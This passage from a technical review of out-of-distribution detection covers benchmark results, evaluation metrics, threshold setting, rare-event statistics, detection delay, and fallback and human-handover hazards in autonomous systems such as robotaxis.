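| ViM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH is the best of the four on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The two results come from different networks, so the dataset may not be the only reason for the change in ranking. Even on ImageNet, ASH did much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced the standard network with a vision transformer, a newer design.

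Scores can also vary by chance from one training run to the next. OpenGAN, a detector that trains a small generative model on the network's features, had an average far-OOD AUROC of 0.55 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.16 over three training runs. The first version of OpenOOD reported only one run per method, which would have hidden this variation.

### What full-spectrum evaluation repairs

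Standard tests don't include altered images of known classes, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. Full-spectrum evaluation adds them as in-distribution data, using corrupted photographs, known classes in other styles, and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The detector has to accept all of these images and reject only the new classes, so its score falls if it relies on style or image quality.

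Most detectors lost more than 10 percentage points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet under this rule, and MSP fell from 0.76 to 0.61. MOS, which sorts classes into groups before choosing among them, had the smallest drop, from 0.73 to 0.66. Many of the detectors in the standard rankings would therefore raise a lot of alarms when the weather or the camera changed.

Full-spectrum evaluation addresses covariate shift, but it uses the same OOD sets, including the contaminated SSB-hard. It also still doesn't account for whether the classifier was right. This omission matters more with the extra images, because the standard network's accuracy on familiar images was 76% in the ordinary test but 54% in the full-spectrum one. A detector with a perfect full-spectrum score would accept all the familiar images, including the 46% that the classifier got wrong.

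### Counting silent failures

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, by Paul Jaeger and colleagues, instead grades detectors by how well they catch the classifier's mistakes. It begins by describing three pitfalls in existing work.

Misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation have the same stated aim, to stop classifiers from failing silently, but researchers in each field test their methods separately. Each field has its own metrics and baselines, and some of those metrics can mislead. For example, a method that made the classifier worse could add mistakes that are easy to detect and so get a higher AUROC for detecting mistakes.

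Tests also leave out most causes of failure. Researchers outside OOD detection mostly used familiar test images, while OOD researchers used new classes and little else. Jaeger and colleagues argue that in most applications it is unrealistic to expect failures to come only from new classes, and never from noise, a different camera or an unusual variety of a known object.

The last is the mismatch described earlier, in which papers promise to catch a classifier's errors and then test for an "outlier" label.

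As a remedy, they recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), a metric from selective classification. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among those inputs. AURC averages the risk over all thresholds, so a lower score is better.

Suppose a detector ranks five inputs from most normal to most unusual, and the classifier's answers in that order are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. If the system accepts the first one, two, three, four or five inputs, its error rate is 0%, 0%, 33%, 25% or 40%. The average of these rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which here is 0.197. If the detector had ranked both wrong answers last, the AURC would have been 0.13. Only a classifier that makes no mistakes can reach zero, so a lower AURC can come from a more accurate classifier as well as from a better ranking.

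A more accurate classifier can have a better AURC even if its confidence score ranks errors less well. ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to predict how likely the classifier is to be right, ranked errors on CIFAR-100 better than a softmax score averaged over 50 runs of the network, each with random parts switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged softmax had an AURC of 67.0, compared with 72.7 for ConfidNet (lower is better, and the paper multiplies both values by 1,000).

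### The FD-Shifts results

FD-Shifts, an experiment by Jaeger and colleagues, covered six collections of familiar images, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The shifts were corruption, new varieties of known classes, and new classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across all these datasets and shifts. Either plain MSP or its averaged version was best or close to best on all the familiar test sets and on every kind of shift except new classes.

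The table compares MSP with Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, using AURC times 1,000. The figures are comparable only within a row, because the number of errors differs from test to test.

| Familiar data | Test | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | New varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
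| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 images | 238 | 219 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 images | 52.7 | 48.8 |

Mahalanobis distance does better in the two rows with new classes, the only kind of test in a standard OOD benchmark. Its lead is small, though, and it is far behind on new varieties of known classes. For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed familiar images that the classifier got wrong, to keep the focus on novelty. That may have helped Mahalanobis distance, because MSP was better at finding errors on familiar house numbers.

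They also found that rounding may have led some earlier papers to underrate softmax. When one logit is much larger than the others, the usual 32-bit precision can round the largest softmax probability to exactly 1. Many images then tie and can't be ranked against each other. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, storing the logits at 64-bit precision cut the AURC of MSP from 3.48 to 0.95. Part of a new detector's lead over a 32-bit softmax baseline may therefore come from rounding.

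FD-Shifts included only a few OOD detectors and predates several popular ones. The *ImageNet-OOD* result mentioned earlier, that MSP was better at detecting wrong answers, partly replicates the FD-Shifts finding with newer detectors and 13 other networks. The test combined ImageNet with ImageNet-OOD and counted every answer on a new class as wrong. MSP had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.841 for maximum logit, 0.825 for ViM and 0.810 for ASH. When sketches of the known classes replaced the ordinary ImageNet photographs, MSP was still first, with 0.768 against 0.647 for ViM. All 13 networks were of an older type, so these results don't show whether the finding holds for newer ones.

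### A weakness of AURC

AURC has a bias of its own. An error that the detector ranks as very normal stays among the accepted inputs at nearly every threshold, and when the system accepts few inputs, that one error makes up a large part of the risk. Compare two invented systems with five inputs each:

| Answers, most normal first | Error rate as the system accepts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 inputs | AURC |
|---|---|---|
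| Wrong, right, right, right, right | 100%, 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% | 0.457 |
| Right, wrong, wrong, right, right | 0%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 40% | 0.413 |

The second system has the better AURC, but it lets through two errors whenever it accepts three or more inputs, while the first never lets through more than one. Most deployed systems accept the great majority of inputs, so the first would usually be safer.

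Traub and colleagues criticised AURC on these grounds in 2024 and proposed dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, instead of by the number of accepted inputs. On that measure the first system averages 0.20 and the second 0.28, which ranks them more sensibly. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that some applications call for checking a particular range of coverage, or a single threshold, instead of the average.

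### Detection and prediction error in materials science

Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026; not the language-model benchmark of the same name) tested detectors on networks that predict physical properties of crystalline materials, such as stiffness or refractive index. These networks output a number instead of a class, so they have no softmax, and all 15 detectors used the networks' features.

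To create a shift, the researchers divided the materials by a chemical or structural rule, such as whether a material is an oxide or whether its crystals are cubic. They used the larger group as the familiar data and the smaller group as the OOD test set. They combined five properties, four network designs and 15 such rules, then dropped the cases with too few materials, which left 264 settings.

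Every detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. The best detector, which measured the angle between a material's features and those of the nearest training example, averaged an AUROC of 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of settings.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled familiar and OOD materials, much like the oracle in Li and colleagues' experiments. For refractive index and one measure of stiffness, its AUROC averaged about 0.60 and came close to 1 in some settings, so the features contained information that the detectors did not use. For the other three properties, it did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues suggest that because a network can predict some properties from coarse quantities such as density, it discards the chemical details that would reveal the shift.

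In 111 of the 264 settings, the networks' average error was no higher on OOD materials than on familiar ones, which makes the near-chance detection less alarming. A rule like "cubic or not" may separate materials that really do differ, but in a way that doesn't affect the prediction. A detector that ignores such a difference does no harm.

Yu and colleagues therefore compared each detector's AUROC with the rise in prediction error, using a straight-line fit:

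AUROC = α + β × log₁₀(average error on OOD materials / average error on familiar materials)

For the best detector, β was 0.60 in the 153 settings where the error rose. If the error on OOD materials is double the error on familiar ones, the logarithm of their ratio is 0.30, and the fit predicts an AUROC 0.18 higher than if the errors were equal. The rise in error accounted for 45% of the variation in AUROC across those settings. Over all 264 settings, β was only 0.32, and the share of variation accounted for was 27%.

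Detectors thus tended to work better where the network's error rose more, which is encouraging for their use in safety. But the relationship is loose, and calculating the rise in error requires the correct answers for the OOD materials, so a developer cannot use the relationship to predict whether a detector will work.

In a separate test, the system refused to make predictions for the materials a detector rated most unusual. The detectors' average scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.37, where 0 means refusing at random and 1 means refusing the worst predictions first. They caught some bad predictions even though they could barely identify OOD materials. The study did not include detectors that require special training or use several networks, which might do better on both tasks.

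### What benchmarks are good for

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that benchmarks exposed these defects. A test that isolates one ability can show why a detector succeeds. *ImageNet-OOD* held the source of the images constant and showed that much of the progress on earlier test sets reflected sensitivity to style. A trial of a complete vehicle would have mixed that effect with the quality of the classifier, the brakes and the vehicle's other parts.

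Benchmarks are also easy enough to run that researchers can repeat them across dozens of networks and detectors. With OpenOOD's software, a researcher can test an ImageNet classifier in a few lines of code, under the same conditions as everyone else. These comparisons have produced useful, unexpected results. For example, training with AugMix, a method that blends altered copies of each image, raised the standard network's ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6% and ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82. Zhang and colleagues also timed the detectors and found that some take orders of magnitude longer than MSP, which could make them too slow for a vehicle whatever their AUROC.

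Low scores are often more informative than high ones. Alongside NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues published simple synthetic images, some resembling what a faulty camera might produce. They expected these images to be easy to detect, but many detectors did poorly on them, including some that did well on natural photographs. If a developer's camera might produce such images, a low score on them is a good reason to reject the detector or add a separate check for camera faults.

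A high score is mainly a reason to test a detector further. *ImageNet-OOD* cautions that results on its dataset may not be a valid indicator for every safety-critical application. For a developer choosing between detectors, the easiest next step is to rerun the comparison on the classifier they intend to deploy, with realistic corruptions as well as new classes, and count the wrong answers each detector accepts. That comparison should include MSP, computed at 64-bit precision, because it takes almost no computation and has often performed best.

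## Thresholds, rare events and false alarms

AUROC averages over every threshold, but developers have to choose one before deployment. Their choice determines how many false alarms the system raises, how many novel inputs it misses and how quickly it reacts.

### One threshold for every kind of input

Some benchmark metrics allow a different threshold for each OOD dataset. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that a deployed system needs a single threshold for all inputs. They tested ODIN, a variant of maximum softmax probability (MSP), on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The third column below uses a separate threshold for each dataset, chosen so that misses and false alarms are equally common. The last column uses one threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

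| OOD images | AUROC | Misses and false alarms, tuned threshold | Misses, single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ImageNet pictures | 0.991 | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Scenes | 0.979 | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| House numbers | 0.899 | 18.5% | 50.9% |

A looser threshold, tuned on CIFAR-100 images, cut the misses on house numbers to 17% but raised false alarms from 5% to almost 20%.

The same researchers propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for scores between 0 and 1, to show how sensitive a detector is to its threshold. One curve plots the share of ID inputs rejected at each threshold, and another plots the share of OOD inputs accepted. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves, so 0 is perfect and random scores give 0.5. The first area equals the mean ID score, and the second equals one minus the mean OOD score. For the ten invented scores used earlier, the mean is 0.29 for ID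 inputs and 0.62 for OOD inputs, so AUTC is (0.29 + 0.38)/2 = 0.335.

Detectors with the same AUROC can have different AUTCs. Suppose one detector gives every familiar image a score of 0.1 and every OOD image 0.9, while another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Both have an AUROC of 1, but their AUTCs are 0.10 and 0.49. A badly placed threshold is much less likely to cause errors with the first detector.

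But AUTC also depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring the ten invented scores changes it from 0.335 to 0.355, even though every decision would stay the same if the threshold were squared too. A better AUTC also doesn't guarantee fewer misses. On the small ImageNet pictures, a second detector, SNGP, had a better (lower) AUTC than ODIN, 0.26 against 0.34, but at the 95% threshold it missed 14% of the pictures and ODIN missed 4%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend also reporting misses and false alarms at one fixed threshold, chosen without using the test images.

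### Setting the threshold without OOD examples

The usual method is to set the threshold so that the detector accepts a fixed share of held-out familiar images, such as 95%. This controls the false-alarm rate, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes, but weighing false alarms against misses requires OOD data.

Conformal calibration adds a formal guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare each new input with n calibration images that played no part in training. With higher scores meaning more unusual, their formula is

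p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

If 19 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A system that rejects inputs with p of 0.05 or less would reject this one. When an image comes from the calibration distribution, the chance of rejecting it is at most 5%, whatever score the detector uses. This guarantee does not limit how many novel inputs the system misses. A detector that assigned scores at random would also satisfy it, but would miss about 95% of novel inputs.

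The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might collect, so the rate from any one set can be higher. About one developer in ten would have an actual rate above 8% with 99 calibration images, or above 6% with 999. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describe stricter procedures that, with high probability, keep the rate from a developer's own calibration set below the target.

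Developers who can put a cost on each kind of mistake can instead choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost per input. With π again standing for the share of novel inputs, that cost is

π × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

This method takes the consequences into account, but developers have to estimate both π and the miss rate. Without real OOD inputs, they can only estimate the miss rate from stand-ins.

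*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (Hahn, Voets and colleagues, 2025) uses a weld-inspection model's mistakes on validation data as stand-ins for out-of-distribution inputs. It chooses the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the share of mistakes flagged minus the share of correct predictions flagged. This rule ignores how rare mistakes are. If the model gets one input in 1,000 wrong, maximising J amounts to treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

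In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a classifier without a few randomly chosen classes, then tuned detectors to catch inputs from the missing classes. For detectors with many settings, this worked better than tuning on random noise or adversarially altered images. The method relies on new kinds of input resembling the held-out classes. They also found that changing the tuning set can change which detector performs best.

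All of these methods also assume that familiar inputs will look the same in operation as they did during calibration. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data to give a 10% false alarm rate but measured 19.4% on test data, across 96 settings, because the spread of the features differed between the two datasets. Thresholds set on held-out test data gave 10.0%.

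Recalibrating on live inputs would help, but without labels nobody can tell harmless drift from real novelty. Balachandran proves that this limits every method. Suppose 5% of a stream is novel and looks exactly like the most unusual 10% of familiar inputs. The novel inputs and their lookalikes together make up 14.5% of the stream. An identical stream could consist entirely of familiar inputs that have drifted, and a detector limited to 10% false alarms could flag at most 10% of that stream. It can therefore catch at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the novel inputs. Balachandran's recalibration method kept false alarms below 10% in every drifting case tested. In the median case, it caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a detector calibrated with labels.

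### A thousand novel inputs in a million

When novel inputs are rare, even a perfect novelty detector catches few of a classifier's errors, and most of an imperfect detector's alarms are false. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are novel, and its detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and 40% of novel ones. It raises 50,350 alarms, 49,950 on familiar inputs and 400 on novel ones, so only 0.8% of the alarms are correct. It also misses the other 600 novel inputs.

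The table keeps the detector the same and changes only how common novelty is:

| Novel inputs per million | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200,000 | 25,000 | 89% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 | 47% | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 49,500 | 7.5% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 49,950 | 0.8% | 600 |
| 100 | 40 | 49,995 | 0.08% | 60 |

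The AUROC is the same in every row because it compares one random OOD input with one random ID input, however many there are of each. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, this detector's AUROC is about 0.84. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on prevalence. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common metric, does too, but benchmarks calculate it with their own mix of ID and OOD inputs.

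If one input in 1,000 is novel and a detector catches 40% of the novel inputs, it must flag no more than one familiar input in 2,500 for at least half its alarms to be real. The usual convention of accepting 95% of familiar inputs means flagging one in 20, which produces about 125 false alarms for each real one. The detector is then worth using only if catching a novel input prevents more than 125 times the harm that a false alarm causes. A detector that triggers a brief, gentle slowdown might meet that test, but one that triggers an emergency stop on a motorway probably would not. How people respond to so many alarms also matters, and a later section covers it.

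Security researchers met this problem early. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting computer intrusions and finds that the field still has no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured how precision changes with the share of targets by running one detector on three pools of data. Precision was 100% when all the cases were targets, 91% when 82% were, and 18% when 10.5% were. The standard formula predicted this drop almost exactly.

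Prevalence can also change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images, including an ensemble that did better than one of the other detectors in the main test. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of that other detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

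Developers can instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard statistical procedure does this with conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets. The procedure works on a batch of inputs, which may suit a hospital reviewing scans overnight but not a car. It also needs a lot of calibration data when novel inputs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 400 novel inputs in a million, and 10% of its alarms are false. It then raises about 444 alarms, each of which needs a p-value of at most 0.000044. Since a p-value based on n calibration images cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), this requires more than 22,000 calibration images.

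Detectors that learn from their own output are especially vulnerable when OOD inputs are rare. Some store the most unusual recent inputs as examples of OOD data and compare later inputs with them. If no novel inputs arrive for a while, these detectors store familiar ones instead, which makes similar familiar inputs more likely to be flagged. Balachandran found that when novel inputs were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were familiar, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average.

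### Successive frames and repeated alarms

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. A false-alarm rate of 5% would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour, but they are unlikely to be spread evenly. One odd shadow may trigger an alarm on every image for ten seconds. If the alarms come in runs of 100, there are 18 separate incidents an hour.

Correlation matters even more for misses. Suppose a novel object appears in 20 consecutive images, and the detector misses it in 60% of images on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing it in all 20 would be about one in 27,000. If whatever hides the object in the first image also hides it in the rest, the chance is 60%. The true figure lies between these two, and we cannot estimate it from a test on separate images.

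Safety targets usually apply to a whole event. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives the example of failing to detect a runway on no more than one landing approach in 10,000. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives a per-image error rate from such a target for a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The system may miss a sign on at most 2 taxi operations in 10,000, and it confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images. If errors are independent, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet the target. Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

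Suppose, though, that low sun hides the sign in all 12 images on one taxi operation in 1,000. The average miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.1%, but the system now misses at least 10 signs in 10,000, five times the target. The same reasoning applies to an OOD detector that must confirm an alarm over several images.

In driving, the length of a run of misses can matter more than their total number. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system that loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses and hits it after five more. The same 14 misses spread over a minute might do no harm. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting another vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, while the length of the gaps in detection had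 a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021) therefore recommends that developers include in the safety case an explicit calculation that connects errors on single frames to dangerous sequences.

### How long an alarm takes

Detection delay is the time between the start of a problem and the first alarm. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, measured it for a software agent landing a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through each run, with 334 steps remaining. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, counting runs with no alarm as 334. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.839, took 49 steps on average.

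The slow detector's threshold was its highest score on held-out normal data. Its scores rose after a fault, which was enough for a good AUROC, but they often stayed below that threshold until late in the run. A lower threshold would have shortened the delay but caused more false alarms.

To notice gradual drift, a monitor has to add up evidence over many inputs. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which dates from 1954, keeps a running total:

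new total = max(0, old total + score − normal average − slack)

With a normal average score of 0.2 and a slack of 0.1, each input adds its score minus 0.3 to a running total. In normal operation the total tends to fall back to zero. If drift raises the average score to 0.5, the total grows by about 0.2 per input and passes an alarm level of 4 after about 20 inputs, even if no score exceeds 0.7. But a single image of an overturned lorry would barely move the total, so a car needs a separate threshold for individual images.

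A monitor that runs for years has many chances to raise a false alarm. Classical methods such as CUSUM usually control the average time between false alarms, which allows one to occur eventually. Newer methods limit the chance of ever raising one. They track the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets that the scores have changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler is unlikely to get rich. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that raising an alarm only when the wealth reaches 100 units keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1% for the whole run. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a similar monitor to safety classifiers.

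This stronger protection slows detection. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove that the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift. Their method comes close to this limit. Ignoring smaller terms, its delay would be about 60% longer for a shift after a million inputs than for one after a thousand. When shifts came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs in their experiments, the method detected them two to five times faster than earlier betting methods.

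The proof of false-alarm control assumes that scores are independent until the shift. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which also accumulates evidence over time, makes the weaker assumption that inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the inputs is equally likely. Successive video frames satisfy neither assumption. Developers could reduce the correlation by sampling frames further apart, but this would lengthen the delay.

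### Ruling out rare misses

A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has a 0.99ⁿ chance of catching n independent novel events in a row, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Developers therefore need about 300 such events without a miss to claim, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 1%. A single miss raises the requirement to about 470 events. Claiming a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 events without a miss.

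Collecting novel inputs in operation is slow. If one input in 1,000 is novel, finding 300 takes about 300,000 inputs. Someone also has to check the inputs the detector accepted, because a missed novel input raises no alarm. A hundred frames of the same overturned lorry are closer to one independent event than to a hundred.

Measuring a rate precisely takes even more data. For the runway-sign network, Pai calculates that developers need 26,393 independent samples to estimate the error rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) estimates that a driving system needs between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion frames, depending on the assumptions.

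Combining components can reduce the amount of testing needed if they fail independently. In the same paper's best case, using two such networks cuts the requirement from 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million, because developers can test each network separately against a looser target. A classifier and its OOD detector are a similar pair, since harm requires the classifier to be wrong and the detector to miss the error. But most detectors use the classifier's own features or logits, so the two can easily fail on the same inputs. Developers therefore have to measure how often both fail together, which brings back much of the testing that separate tests would have avoided.

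The test events must also resemble the novel inputs the system will meet. A detector that catches 300 foxes in a row may still miss most wolves, and testing it on another 3,000 foxes would not reveal this. To claim a miss rate below 1% for wolves as well, developers need about 300 independent encounters with wolves.

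## Measuring how much hazard a detector removes

Even a detector with a well-chosen threshold and a known miss rate only raises an alarm, and a correct alarm can come too late to help, as in the earlier example of the car and the stop sign.

The harm an alarm prevents is a difference between two outcomes:

harm prevented = expected harm if the system carries on − expected harm if it uses the fallback

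A late alarm shrinks the difference between the hazard of carrying on and the hazard of using the fallback, because by then both lead to much the same outcome. After a false alarm, carrying on would have been fairly safe, so any risk in the fallback can make the difference negative. Even a correct alarm can do harm if the fallback is more dangerous than the classifier's mistake. The cost rule described earlier used a fixed penalty for rejecting an input, but in a moving machine that penalty changes from second to second. Sudden braking carries little risk on an empty street but a great deal on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

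*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* reports that most studies of monitors do not investigate what the system does after an alarm.

### Stopping

A simpler controller could take over after an alarm, but a machine that relies on a neural network for perception often has no simpler perception system to fall back on. Developers therefore tend to choose emergency braking or a handover to a person. The same survey warns that braking may be unsafe on a motorway and that a handover can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed.

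A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a fallback can injure someone. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses two investigation reports to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash. Its software had wrongly identified a side impact and had not recognised that she was under the car. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the manoeuvre was already under way.

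The pull-over relied on perception that had just failed. A collision triggered it here, but an OOD alarm can lead to the same problem. A separate check helped limit the harm by detecting wheel slip and stopping the car, when the manoeuvre might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote assistance. He suggests it may have been designed to pull over because cities had criticised robotaxis for stopping in traffic and blocking streets.

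Designers can reduce these dangers by preparing the fallback in advance, as in the control system mentioned earlier. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* first identifies states in which the machine can stay safe without full knowledge of its situation. During normal operation, the controller keeps a feasible plan for reaching one of them. A delivery drone, for example, might stay within reach of an open field where it could land without its camera. This is the strongest answer to the worry that an alarm leaves the system with nowhere safe to go, but the plan starts only if the monitor detects the failure.

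### Handing over to a person

Drivers vary widely in how quickly they can take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that ask the driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 cases, cited in the review, found an average of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds, before the driver begins to steer or brake.

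The average takeover time is a poor basis for design because a minority of drivers take much longer. Takeover time also depends on traffic. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 in dense traffic. Much of the evidence comes from simulators, and real cars may give different results. The average was 1.14 seconds in manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers.

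Liang and colleagues found that warning drivers earlier than necessary improves outcomes, but that outcomes get worse if the extra time is too long. One danger is that drivers mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

The first seconds after a handover can also be dangerous. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads and analyzed 2,031 in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off on average.

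These figures don't show that the handovers caused the danger, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until someone brakes hard enough, whoever is driving. The systems also required constant supervision, and many drivers took over without any request. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started before the system switched off. A driver who is reading when an OOD alarm sounds would not already be braking or steering. The study still suggests that developers should count the seconds after a handover as part of the hazard.

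Alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones, can cancel the benefit of a higher detection rate. The drivers who dismiss early requests are only indirect evidence of it, since their problem is the timing of alarms rather than the number. Suppose one detector catches 80 of 100 hazards but raises so many false alarms that operators act on only half of its alarms. Another catches 60, and operators act on 90% of its alarms. The first has the higher detection rate but prevents at most 40 accidents, while the second prevents at most 54.

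Remote staff can also receive too many genuine requests at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in already congested streets, which made the congestion worse. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025).

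Detector tests rarely include an overloaded fallback because they treat each alarm separately. An unfamiliar event that affects a whole city triggers alarms across the city at once. Suppose 1,000 driverless cars each request help from an operator once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute. Two operators can handle that. If a blackout makes every car request help five times an hour, the company needs more than 80.

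### Another sensor, or no answer

A classifier with no label for a fox cannot identify one correctly, however clear the picture. A backup camera may solve a camera failure, and software can sometimes remove fog or noise from an image, but neither supplies the missing label. The survey of monitors therefore says that the response to novelty should not depend on a better prediction. For example, a laser sensor could still measure the distance to an unknown object. The survey also suggests falling back on a broader label, such as "vehicle" when the system is unsure whether it sees a car or a truck.

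When a system that advises people withholds its answer, the person's decision depends partly on what the system tells them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this with people judging wildlife-conservation data. They were considerably more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred to them but did not see its prediction. An uncertain prediction may sway the person who was supposed to provide an independent check.

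*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding predictions partly offset the harm that inaccurate AI advice did to clinicians' treatment decisions. But clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained missed significantly more cases that needed action (false negatives). They may have taken the missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong. A developer who assumes that people do as well after an abstention as they do on their own could therefore overestimate the benefit of abstaining.

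If a system usually warns people when it is unsure, they may over-rely on it when it gives no warning, including when the detector has missed an error. Studies of ordinary AI advice suggest how harmful a wrong answer can then be. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly despite a wrong estimate, the trainees still managed the case according to that estimate. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable to over-reliance and recommends showing users how confident the system is.

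*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that both wrong and missing AI prompts can mislead radiologists in experiments, but that the evidence does not establish how often this causes harm in routine work.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To measure what a monitor contributes, developers have to compare the whole system with and without it. In another 2022 paper, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guérin and colleagues propose a common way to do so. The developers choose two functions. The safety return S(x) represents how the response to input x affects future hazards, and the mission return M(x) represents how it affects useful work. Higher is better for both. Three averages over the test inputs then describe the monitor:

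safety gain = average of [S with the monitor − S without it]

residual hazard = average of [best possible S − S with the monitor]

availability cost = average of [M without the monitor − M with it]

In the sum of safety gain and residual hazard, the return with the monitor cancels out:

safety gain + residual hazard = average of [best possible S − S without the monitor]

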